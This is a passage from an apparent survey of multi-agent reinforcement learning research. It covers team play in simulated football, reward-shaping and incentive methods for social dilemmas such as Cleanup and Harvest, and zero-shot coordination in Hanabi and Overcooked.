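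- **Attention to others.** The researchers replaced the teammate's position in a player's observation with other possible positions and measured how much the player's action probabilities changed. This effect grew once the players stopped crowding the ball, and it was larger than the effect of moving either opponent.
- **A staged situation.** One player had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it, and a teammate waited on the left or right. In 100 trials for each side, an early version of the agent completed 0 and 31 passes, and a later version 76 and 56. Interceptions fell from 100 and 90 to 24 and 27.

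The staged situation is the strongest evidence because it shows that the later player's kick depended on where its teammate was, whereas a pass in an ordinary game can be a lucky bounce.

### Football with human-like bodies

In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) replaced these simple bodies with humanoids that had 56 joint movements to control. Population training alone was not enough for such complex bodies, so training had three stages. The players first learned to move by imitating an hour and 45 minutes of recordings of human footballers. They then practised four drills: following a target, dribbling, shooting and kicking to a target. In the last stage, populations of 16 players played two-a-side matches.

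The players again responded mainly to the ball at first. After about five hours of matches, the ball's position influenced a player's actions 40 times as much as the teammate's position did, but by the end of training this ratio had fallen below 5. When one player was within two metres of the ball, its teammate stayed out of that area more than 85 per cent of the time. About 6 per cent of touches were passes of at least five metres, and about 40 per cent of passes travelled more than ten metres. The players also got better at standing where a pass could lead to a goal, according to a measure from professional football analysis that was not part of their reward.

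The coordination was far from reliable, however. In a staged test like the earlier one, the player with the ball kicked towards its teammate's side 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from kicking to a random side.

The rewards probably helped the players divide the work. In the 2019 version, every player earned reward for running towards the ball. Here, only the player closest to the ball on each team did, so a more distant teammate gained nothing by chasing it unless it could get there first. The players still crowded the ball on the first day, so this rule was not enough by itself.

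Liu and colleagues also tried to reward teamwork directly, with one bonus for kicking towards a teammate and another for spreading out across the pitch. These players did worse than players without the bonuses, and they moved the ball towards the opponents' goal about 30 per cent more slowly. The bonuses competed with scoring, and the researchers suspect that a population of 16 was too small to balance so many reward weights well.

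### What a population adds and what it costs

An agent trained by ordinary self-play can learn to rely on habits it shares with its partner and to exploit its opponent's particular mistakes. A population provides more varied partners and opponents, at least where the matchmaking mixes the teams. The humanoid players faced varied opponents, but each player's teammate was always a copy of itself, so they got no practice with unfamiliar partners.

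The agents in one population can still be too similar. In the 2019 football experiments, the agent with the highest Elo rating in a tournament of trained teams did worse than another version against three teams kept aside for evaluation. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the training population lacked diversity. Results among the three evaluation teams also formed a cycle. A won or drew 59.7 per cent of its matches against B, B 71.1 per cent against C, and C 65.3 per cent against A. In such a cycle, which agent is fittest depends on the other agents in the population.

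Copying reduces diversity further. In the 2019 football population, an agent could copy another as soon as its expected win rate against it fell below 47 per cent, a gap of only 21 rating points. The capture-the-flag paper lists the difficulty of keeping a population diverse among the limits of its method, and also calls the selection greedy. A set of rewards that would produce a better player after another 50,000 games may be replaced because the agent using it is losing now.

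The search also takes a lot of computing. Each capture-the-flag agent played about 450,000 games, or more than four years of continuous play, and 1,920 games ran at once. The humanoid players trained for six weeks on 4,096 processors that simulated matches and 128 more machines that ran the networks.

### A shared goal or behaviour that wins

Capture the flag agents were selected for team victories, but they learned from rewards tied to flags and tags. In an ordinary game, it is hard to tell whether a trained agent is pursuing victory, pursuing captures for their own sake, or following a set of routines that usually end in a capture.

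The test without opponents is weak evidence against the idea that the agents learned only the narrowest routines. They collected 37 flags per match, not far below the 44 collected by agents trained on that task. But an agent pursuing victory would collect flags in this test, as would one pursuing captures, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two goals. Jaderberg and colleagues did not run a more useful test, which would put a team one flag ahead with a minute left. An agent that pursues victory should then guard its base, while one that pursues captures should attack.

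The humanoid players' value functions predicted each reward separately. The predicted reward from scoring tended to be higher when the ball travelled towards a teammate (a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4), so the players had evidently learned that a teammate with the ball is useful. In one match that the researchers examined closely, though, the reward for running to the ball made up most of a player's predicted reward, and scoring became important only around the shot.

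Behaviour that looks like loyalty can also be temporary. An agent that follows its flag-carrying teammate seems to be protecting it, but the agents mostly stopped doing this as they got better at winning. The matchmaking drew new teams for every game, so a teammate in one game could be an opponent in the next, and selection never favoured helping a particular partner beyond a single game.

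## Cleanup and Harvest: giving self-interested agents a stake in the group

The capture-the-flag agents had individual rewards, but selection kept the rewards that helped a team beat its opponents. In other settings there is no opposing team, and the conflict is within the group. Each agent does best by taking what it can, but if they all do this, they all end up with less. Researchers study this conflict in two games about collecting apples, Cleanup and Harvest. Some make each agent's reward depend on how the other agents are doing. Others leave the agents selfish but let them reward one another.

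### Dilemmas that take many moves

The prisoner's dilemma treats cooperation as a single choice. In real dilemmas, cooperating takes time and skill, and an agent has to learn how to do it. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, extended the idea to games of many moves. They take a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting ones, play them against each other, and enter the average returns in a two-by-two table. R is the return from mutual cooperation and P the return from mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a *sequential social dilemma* if

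R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S

T > R means a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, which the paper calls greed. P > S means a player loses by cooperating alone, which the paper calls fear. The prisoner's dilemma has both, while the stag hunt has only fear.

In the game Gathering, two players collect apples that grow back after a delay. A player can fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove the target from the game for a while. A hit earns no reward, so the only reason to shoot is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million steps of training, agents shot often when apples were scarce and a hit removed the rival for a long time. They shot less when apples were plentiful. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey, and both earn a reward if both are nearby when it is caught. Raising that reward or widening the area that counts as nearby made them hunt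 together more often.

Both games produced the payoff table of a prisoner's dilemma, but Leibo and colleagues found a change that encouraged cooperation in one and discouraged it in the other. The table does not show how hard each behaviour is to learn.

### The two apple games

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used larger groups in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Five agents play on a grid for 1,000 steps. Each agent sees a window of 15 by 15 squares and gets 1 point for each apple it picks.

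In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard some distance from a river, and they grow more slowly as waste builds up in the river. Waste appears on about half of all steps, and once it covers 40 per cent of the river, no apples grow. Each game starts just past that point, so an agent has to leave the orchard and clean the river before anyone can eat. Cleaning earns no reward, and the apples go to whoever is in the orchard. The clean river is a *public good* because everyone benefits from it, whether or not they helped clean it.

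Harvest has no river. An apple grows back only if other apples remain within two squares, with these probabilities at each step:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

Cutting a patch from three apples to one therefore makes regrowth ten times slower, and picking the last apple stops it permanently. An agent that leaves the last apple gains only if the other four agents leave it too.

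In both games, agents can also fine each other. A fine costs the agent that imposes it 1 point and its target 50.

Selfish agents, which are trained only on their own rewards, do badly in both games. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) found that the total reward of a group of five such agents settled at about 0 in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest, which is what they get by picking apples as fast as they can. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) describe how selfish agents reach this outcome. At first they fine each other so much that everyone's score is negative. They soon learn to stop, but they do not learn to clean or to spare the last apples.

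### One prosocial hunter

The simplest remedy is to add some of the other agents' reward to each agent's own. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked what happens if a designer can do this for only one agent of a pair. That agent learns from

(1 − s) × own reward + s × partner's reward

For two players, s = 0.5 is the same as a reward-mixing weight τ of 1.

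In a stag hunt, one such agent can be enough. In the earlier example, stag was the better choice for a selfish hunter only if it was more than 75 per cent confident that its partner would also hunt stag. Full sharing lowered that threshold to 37.5 per cent. If both hunters start out 50 per cent confident, the selfish one hunts hare and the prosocial one hunts stag. If the selfish hunter sees its partner hunt stag often enough before the partner gives up, its confidence passes 75 per cent and it switches to stag as well.

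Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that if s is high enough for either player, the pair always ends up hunting stag. Let g be the payoff for hunting stag alone, c the payoff for hunting hare while the partner tries for stag, and m the payoff when both hunt hare. Hunting stag is the better choice whatever the partner does when s > (m − g)/(c − g). With g = 0, c = 3 and m = 1, s must exceed only one third. But if hunting hare yields 3 whatever the partner does, the threshold is 1, and the agent would have to ignore its own reward entirely. In that game, a moderate s makes it more likely that both hunt stag but doesn't guarantee it.

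In the two-player game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, but larger groups were harder. Among five agents connected in a star, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased cooperation, but when all five were connected to each other, one prosocial agent had little influence. In another game, each of five players chose an effort from 0 to 5 and earned a multiple of the group's lowest effort, minus its own effort. Coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial. If everyone is at 2 and one player moves to 3, that player loses 1 and nobody gains, so the group's total also falls and sharing the reward doesn't make the move worthwhile.

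Cleanup is harder than a stag hunt because a selfish agent prefers the orchard even when it is sure the others will clean. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in such a dilemma.

### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues took their remedy from behavioural economics. In a model by Fehr and Schmidt, people dislike unequal outcomes in both directions:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α × (average of max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0)) − β × (average of max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0))

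The averages run over the other players j. The α term penalizes a player for falling behind, loosely "envy", and the β term penalizes it for being ahead, loosely "guilt". Players rarely pick apples at the same moment, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals in which older rewards count for less and less. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Suppose one agent's running total is 10 and the other four have 0. With β = 0.05, the leader loses 0.5 per step until the others catch up. With α = 5, each of the others loses 5 × 10/4 = 12.5 per step. Any of them can remove that penalty by fining the leader. The agent that issues the fine loses 1 point, and the leader's total drops from 10 to −40.

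Each penalty worked in a different game. In Cleanup, when five agents had the guilt penalty, two of them consistently cleaned. Cleaning lets the others eat, which quickly reduces the penalty for being ahead. The envy penalty did not help there, because a fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, a single agent with the envy penalty was enough to make the group sustainable. It fined agents that picked too much, though the fines used up a large part of what the group gained. The guilt penalty brought only a small improvement in Harvest.

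The penalties also arrive early. Without them, an agent that strips a patch in Harvest would face the consequences only hundreds of steps later, when it is hard to connect the empty patch with the apples it picked. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. Inequity aversion therefore solves part of the credit assignment problem as well as part of the conflict of interest.

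### Populations with mixed preferences

Hughes and colleagues set the two weights by hand. McKee and colleagues asked whether every agent in a population should have the same preferences at all. They used *social value orientation*, a measure from psychology of how a person would divide resources between themselves and others, and expressed it as an angle. If an agent earns rᵢ and the others earn r̄ on average, the observed angle is

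θ = arctan(r̄ / rᵢ)

An agent that earns 3 while the others average 4 is at 53°. At 0° it has everything, at 45° everyone has the same, and at 90° the others have everything. Each agent has a target angle and learns from

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w × |target angle − θ|

where w sets how much the preference counts. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30, drawing five agents at random for each game of Cleanup or of HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In uniform populations, all agents had the same target. In mixed ones, targets varied around a mean. The table shows the group's average total reward and, in brackets, how equally the agents shared it, where 1 means that all received the same.

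| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 (0.91) | 319 (0.64) |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

The altruists did well as a group, but their rewards were very unequal. Even when all five agents want the others to have the apples, some agents have to eat them. Most came to work for the others' benefit, while a few specialised in eating. McKee and colleagues compare this with the lazy agents of Sunehag and colleagues. Such specialists have learned only half of the task and depend on other agents to do the rest.

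In the mixed populations with a mean of 75°, more agents did both jobs. McKee and colleagues examined one successful population in each game. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets cleaned more and left for the river while there were still apples to pick. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets stayed further from other agents and more often left the last apple in a patch alone.

It is less certain how much of this is due to the mixture. There was no uniform population at 75°, so the best mixed populations differ from the altruists in both average target and variety. Among mixed populations with a high mean target, a wider spread of targets went with somewhat higher median rewards in HarvestPatch. In Cleanup, where the mixed populations had their largest lead, the spread had no clear effect of this kind. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential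 Social Dilemmas* (2023) still describes the link between varied preferences and success with unfamiliar partners as under-explored.

### Evolving concern for others

Wang and colleagues had evolution choose the preferences. Each agent's training reward was its apples and fines plus the output of a small reward network:

rᵢ = rᵢ(game) + vᵀ max(0, Wᵀf + b)

Here f lists all five players' recent rewards, with the weight of each past reward halving about every 27 steps. The reward network has only two hidden units, and evolution adjusts its weights v, W and b. Otherwise, training followed the population-based procedure used for capture the flag, with 50 agents.

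When each agent had its own reward network and met the others at random, evolution produced selfish agents. The group did no better in Cleanup than it did without reward networks, and only moderately better in Harvest. Suppose one agent's network leads it to clean, which lets it eat 10 more apples and the other four eat 20 more each. All five gain, but the cleaner is now the least successful, so the evolutionary procedure copies the others.

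Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in two ways. The first was to match agents by how cooperative they had recently been, so that cleaners mostly played with cleaners. Combined with individual reward networks, this matching produced very high scores, but without them it achieved nothing. Matching also requires a reliable measure of cooperation, which the designers had because they could count how much each agent cleaned.

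The second way was to separate the two networks. In each game, the five agents had different policy networks but shared one reward network drawn from a separate population. Selection depended on the agent's own score for a policy network and on the group's total score for a reward network. A reward network that encouraged cleaning was now credited with all 90 extra apples in the example. With random matching, these groups did as well as the matched ones and as well as agents with hand-tuned inequity aversion.

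The evolved preferences differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. Harvest produced a more complicated network with large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because an agent there has to respond to others taking too much as well as too little. All the agents had perfect knowledge of each other's rewards, which is rarely available outside a simulation.

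### The plain group total

Designers could avoid most of this complexity by giving all five agents the group's total reward. The conflict of interest would disappear, because cleaning raises the total no matter who eats the apples. Hughes and colleagues reject this option, arguing that it produces lazy agents and misleading rewards, that the problem gets worse as groups grow, and that agents trained this way adapt too closely to their particular teammates. They also wanted to study how cooperation could emerge among individuals, and a team reward presupposes that cooperation.

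Hughes and colleagues base their argument mainly on the two-agent experiments of Sunehag and colleagues. They did not train a team on the full group reward in Cleanup or Harvest for comparison. However, to confirm that Cleanup is a dilemma, they prevented some agents from cleaning and gave the others a small share of the group's reward to encourage them to clean. Partial sharing evidently helps at least some agents learn the task.

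Learning from the group's total reward should still be difficult. Cleaning increases that reward only later, after apples have grown and others have picked them. Meanwhile, the cleaner also receives points for apples that would have grown anyway. StarCraft agents learned despite similar noise, but their reward came almost immediately after a good shot.

There is also the practical objection that agents with different owners may not accept a common reward, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*.

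### Paying other agents

Yang and colleagues let agents keep their own goals and give each other rewards. Their simplest example is the Escape Room. In the two-player version, one player gets 10 points for leaving through a door, but the door opens only while the other pulls a lever and loses 1 point for doing so. Selfish learners never get out. But if the player at the door gives the other 2 points for pulling the lever, the lever-puller ends up with 1 point and the player at the door keeps 8.

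Giving agents an extra action for handing over reward is not enough, because ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the benefits of an action within the same game. A payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after it has learned from the payment, often many games later. Yang and colleagues therefore train a separate incentive function for each agent, in a method called LIO:

1. The agents play a game. Each receives its own reward plus whatever the others' incentive functions pay it for its actions.
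2. Each agent updates its policy using this total.
3. The agents play again with the new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own reward from the second game, minus a cost for what it paid out in the first.

The last step uses the chain rule. If η are the parameters of agent i's incentive function, θⱼ is agent j's updated policy and Jᵢ is agent i's return from the game, then

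∂Jᵢ/∂η = Σⱼ (∂θⱼ/∂η)ᵀ ∂Jᵢ/∂θⱼ

The first factor measures how a reward given to agent j changes what j learns, and the second measures how that change affects agent i. In Cleanup, an agent in the orchard can learn that it gets more apples when it rewards another agent for cleaning.

Yang and colleagues prove that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, assuming exact gradients. In their experiments, the agents consistently found the best solution to the Escape Room and a nearly optimal division of labour in Cleanup. However, the basic method requires each agent to know exactly how the others learn. Otherwise, it has to model them by observing or estimating their observations, actions and rewards.

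Other schemes transfer reward in simpler ways. In *Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange*, or MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value in two steps, a request and a response. In market schemes, pairs of agents make agreements. For example, an agent that picks apples could promise a fifth of its future reward to one that cleans. The cleaner would then earn 20 points for every 100 apples its partner picked, without picking any itself.

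### How much reward has to change hands

An agent that hands over part of its reward has less reason to look after its own share, so a designer may want to transfer as little as possible. In *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) look for the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while the action that is best for the group is still everyone's dominant choice. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, cooperation became dominant when τ exceeded 0.8. Just above that threshold, each player keeps just under 60 per cent of its reward and passes the rest to its partner.

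The same calculation shows what group size does. Suppose one act of cleaning costs an agent 1 apple and produces 3 more, which five agents share equally, so that each gets 0.6. Each agent keeps a share k of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Cleaning then changes the cleaner's final reward by

k × (0.6 − 1) + (1 − k) × 0.6 = 0.6 − k

so it pays only if agents keep less than 60 per cent. With ten agents and the same 3 apples, they can keep less than 30 per cent.

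Transfers change the rewards that agents learn from, whereas *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) changes the learning step. In the five-agent example, cleaning leaves the cleaner with 0.4 fewer apples but raises the group's total by 2, so an update that follows the agent's own reward moves away from cleaning, while one that follows the total moves towards it. The paper's method adjusts the updates to draw agents towards stable solutions for the group, while still taking individual rewards into account. But the agent in the example would still get more apples by staying in the orchard, so a self-interested owner would have no reason to install such a learning rule. A transfer avoids this problem by making cleaning the more rewarding choice for the agent.

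### When the reward scale changes

Most payments and penalties are sized for one particular game. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the rewards change but the dilemma stays the same, for instance because prices rise or a sensor drifts. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors get −2 each. A lone defector gets 0 and its partner gets −3.

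MATE needs a token worth at least 1 point in this game. If every reward becomes ten times as large, the token must be worth at least 10. LIO learned to cooperate with the original rewards but did worse when they were rescaled, because the size of the incentives it learns to give depends on the size of the rewards. Social value orientation probably has a similar weakness. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the angles unchanged, so the preference would count for only a tenth as much against the agent's own reward.

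Inequity aversion failed to produce cooperation at either scale, possibly because the guilt penalty was too small to deter defection. An agent that defects against a cooperator gains 1 point and finishes 3 points ahead, so in a single round the penalty outweighs the gain only if β is above one third. At 0.05, the value that worked best in the apple games, the penalty would be only 0.15 points. Multiplying the payoffs multiplies both the gain and the penalty, so it does not change which is larger.

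Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE, a scheme in which the agents' rewards determine the size of the payments. An agent whose result is at least as good as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported reward. The sender adds the lowest reply it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it has sent from its own.

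In the first round of the example, one player defects, and only the defector is satisfied with the result. The defector sends 0, and the cooperator replies −3 − 0 = −3. The defector's training reward falls from 0 to −3, while the cooperator's rises from −3 to −3 − (−3) = 0, so the players have in effect swapped payoffs. Cooperating is now better than defecting against both a cooperator (−1 instead of −3) and a defector (0 instead of −2). Multiplying all the payoffs by ten, or adding the same amount to each, does not change which choice is better.

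Altmann and colleagues report that in experiments with changing rewards, including longer social dilemmas, DRIVE maintained cooperation where earlier methods did not. They add that DRIVE makes cooperation the better choice but does not guarantee that agents will learn it. It also depends on agents taking part honestly, because an agent that never sends its reward receives no replies and so avoids the penalty for defecting.

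### A selfish newcomer

That loophole illustrates a general objection, which is that designers can give their own agents concern for others, but an agent from elsewhere may have none. If an agent that learns from a fully shared reward plays the earlier prisoner's dilemma with a selfish agent, the selfish agent defects and gets 5, while the other cooperates and gets 0. The cooperator's training reward is the average, 2.5, and would fall to 1 if it also defected, so training gives it no reason to stop cooperating.

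Hughes and colleagues concede that their agents with the guilt penalty are "quite exploitable". These agents sustained cooperation in Cleanup only when they made up all or most of the group. In the evolution experiments, random matching and individual selection likewise produced selfish reward networks. An agent that only eats while the rest of its group cleans will score higher than any of them, so any method that copies the highest scorer will copy that agent.

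Rewarding other agents, as LIO does, avoids part of this problem because the recipient doesn't need to care about anyone else. A selfish newcomer that is still learning from its rewards should respond to these incentives, but one that has stopped learning will keep eating apples.

The oldest response is reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who cooperate and withdrawing from those who don't. Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend conditional strategies of this kind for games where a purely prosocial agent would lose out. DRIVE applies the idea to rewards, and its loophole shows that reciprocity requires some way to detect a defector that does not announce itself.

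Sanctions can work even if only one agent imposes them, as the fines in Harvest showed. But each fine removes 51 points from the group, counting the losses of both agents. Fining is also a public good. The agent that fines loses points while everyone benefits from the apples it saves, so selfish agents learn to leave fining to others. Hughes and colleagues' agent kept fining because the envy penalty made it worthwhile. A fine in Harvest also doesn't stop its target from picking apples, so it changes the behavior only of agents that are still learning. The beam in Gathering would restrain even an agent that isn't learning, because it takes a player out of the game for a time.

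Reputation lets agents share the work of detection. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained groups of ten agents that meet in random pairs. Each agent keeps a rating between −1 and 1 for every other agent. Before a meeting, it updates its ratings through a form of gossip, using the ratings held by its neighbours in a social network. It then uses its rating of its partner to choose an action, and afterwards revises that rating based on what both of them did in their last two meetings.

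Song and colleagues' agents learn how to judge each other and how to act from the rewards of the game, with a small extra term that pulls their ratings towards their neighbours' average. Earlier methods gave agents a fixed rule for judging each other or rewarded them directly for a good reputation. The method was tested on two games. In one, an agent can give up some reward so that its partner gains more than it lost. In the other, an agent gains 1 by taking any coin, but its partner loses 2 if the coin was the partner's colour. Cooperation and a common way of judging others emerged together in several kinds of network, and the agents also adapted to groups that already had a reputation system.

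A newcomer starts with a neutral rating of 0 and can exploit its first few partners before the others learn of it. After that, they can refuse to help it while still helping everyone else, because each meeting involves only two agents. In Cleanup, agents can't withhold help from just one free rider, because a cleaner that stops work to punish it also takes the apples away from the other three players.

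## Hanabi and Overcooked: one goal, incompatible conventions

A selfish newcomer can exploit the agents in Cleanup because their interests conflict. In the card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked, all players receive the same score, so a newcomer cannot gain at the others' expense. It can still ruin the game, because agents that train together develop conventions the newcomer has not learned.

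These habits may be equally good, unlike the two stable outcomes of the stag hunt. As in the earlier matching game, they fail only when agents with different habits meet. *Zero-shot coordination* means working with a partner from a separate training run, with no practice or prior agreement.

### Private codes in Hanabi

Hanabi players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. A perfect score is 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own, so they rely on hints. To give a hint, a player names a colour or a number and points out all of a partner's cards that match it. Hints are limited, and the game ends if the team plays three cards out of order.

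A hint can also have a second, private meaning. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), one player says "blue" to make the other play the leftmost card. Training on the team reward favours such codes because each hint then conveys more information. But the choice of blue is arbitrary, and another pair could just as well use red.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how much damage these codes do. They trained 12 agents with each of four versions of SAD, a strong self-play method for Hanabi. The 12 agents differed in their random starting points and network designs. Each agent played with a copy of itself and, in cross-play, with the other 11 agents trained with the same version.

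| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they can't be used to predict the differences in cross-play. In one failed pairing, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

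Card prediction is an extra training task in which agents predict whether each of their cards is playable. It encourages them to rely on the literal meaning of hints. Other-Play, the paper's main proposal, instead makes arbitrary codes useless during training.

### Ten levers

Hu and colleagues explain Other-Play with a simpler game. Two strangers each pick one of ten levers, and they score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9.

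A pair trained by self-play settles on one of the nine levers and earns 1 point every time. The choice of lever depends on chance during training, so two agents from different pairs match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would have earned 0.9 if both had picked the odd lever.

Self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest return J(π¹, π²), where π¹ and π² are the two players' policies. Other-Play maximises

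the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all symmetries φ

A *symmetry* is a relabelling that leaves the game's rules and payoffs unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. During Other-Play training, the agent's partner is a copy of itself with randomly swapped labels. If the agent always pulls "lever 3", its partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, and the pair averages 0.11. The odd lever has no equivalent to swap with, so choosing it always earns 0.9. An agent trained this way would still choose the odd lever if it paid only 0.12.

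Hanabi's symmetries are the ways to rename its colours, and *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) notes that there are 5! = 120 of them. In each training game, the two players see differently renamed colours. When one says "blue", the other hears "blue" only about one time in five, so a code that depends on that colour mostly fails. The hint's literal meaning stays correct, because the renaming also applies to the cards and the stacks. A player who learns that two of its cards belong on the green stack can still use that fact.

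Agents trained with Other-Play can also learn conventions that treat all colours alike. One such agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are renamed.

The method also requires designers to know the symmetries in advance, which Cui, Hu and colleagues note are computationally hard to find in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022). They instead use a sequence of agents in which the first plays at random and each later agent learns to play well with the one before it. Since random moves contain no code, the second agent can rely only on literal information. Hu and colleagues had already tried this, but their cross-play scores never rose above 7. Cui and colleagues trained all the agents at the same time and report results competitive with other methods. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extended Other-Play with learned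 symmetries that go beyond relabelling.

### Hanabi with people

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games with Other-Play and 85 per cent with self-play. The usual rules score such a game as 0, but these averages count the points earned before the last mistake. On the same decks, the Other-Play agent scored higher 15 times, tied twice and scored lower three times.

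The self-play agent in this test scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random starting point, so it was not one of the agents in the table that failed at cross-play. Good cross-play within one training method therefore does not guarantee good play with people, who have not been through that training.

*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that older agents with hand-written conventions had already averaged about 15 points with people, and that people still regarded such agents as better teammates. Pairs of people on one Hanabi website averaged 17. These figures come from different players, so they are only roughly comparable.

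### Collisions in the kitchen

Both players in Overcooked can see the whole kitchen, so they need no secret codes. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In it, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Both receive 20 points for each soup.

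The five kitchens require different kinds of coordination. In Coordination Ring, the cooks can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, but they collide if they choose opposite directions. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates them, and one has to pass ingredients to the other. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them around it.

Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained by self-play, by population-based training, and with a model of human play. To build this model, they recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a network to imitate the players. They built a second model from separate recordings to stand in for people in tests.

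The first two groups did very well with partners from their own group and much worse with the human stand-in. In a study with 60 people, the agents trained with the human model scored higher than both other groups in three kitchens and about as well as the better of those groups in the other two kitchens. The difference was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned their partner's habits and adjusted to them.

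In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually acted as if traffic should move in one direction, and they kept colliding with human partners until the humans gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only the top pot. If a human filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top one.

Mixed teams of people and agents had done well in Dota 2 and capture the flag, but Carroll and colleagues suspect that they did well because of the agents' individual skill. They also explain that agents can train without people for competitive games because an opponent's mistakes can help the agent. For example, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent and expects 3 points may get 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, an agent that expects 8 points with a perfect partner may get only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

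### Training with beginners

Recording people is expensive, and Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, found a way to avoid it. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play or FCP, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. Save each one at the start, when it acts at random, once it earns half its final reward, and at the end.
2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to play well with all of them.

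The separate training runs produce different conventions, and the saved versions have different levels of skill. Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them. In ordinary population training, the agents learn together and drift towards the same way of playing.

The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game with partners that the agents had not trained with.

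| Test partner | FCP | Fully trained partners only | Fully trained partners with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Including the less skilled versions more than doubled the score with the human model. The number of training runs mattered less. FCP still delivered 8.4 soups with only four runs, and going from 32 runs to 128 raised the score only from 10.6 to 10.8.

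In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with various agents and said after every second game which of their last two partners they preferred. Teams with FCP delivered the most soups overall. People also preferred FCP to every other type of agent, though only narrowly to the agents trained on human data (p = 0.047). They clearly preferred agents trained on human data to agents from ordinary population training, even though they delivered about as many soups with each.

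FCP agents also used both pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant wrote that some partners seemed to know they had to move around people, while others got "stuck" until the person moved.

### Convention or inexperience?

Agents may also fail with partners they didn't train with simply because those partners lead them into situations they didn't see in training. Carroll and colleagues (2019) thought this explanation unlikely. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue that it explains most of the failures between agents in Overcooked.

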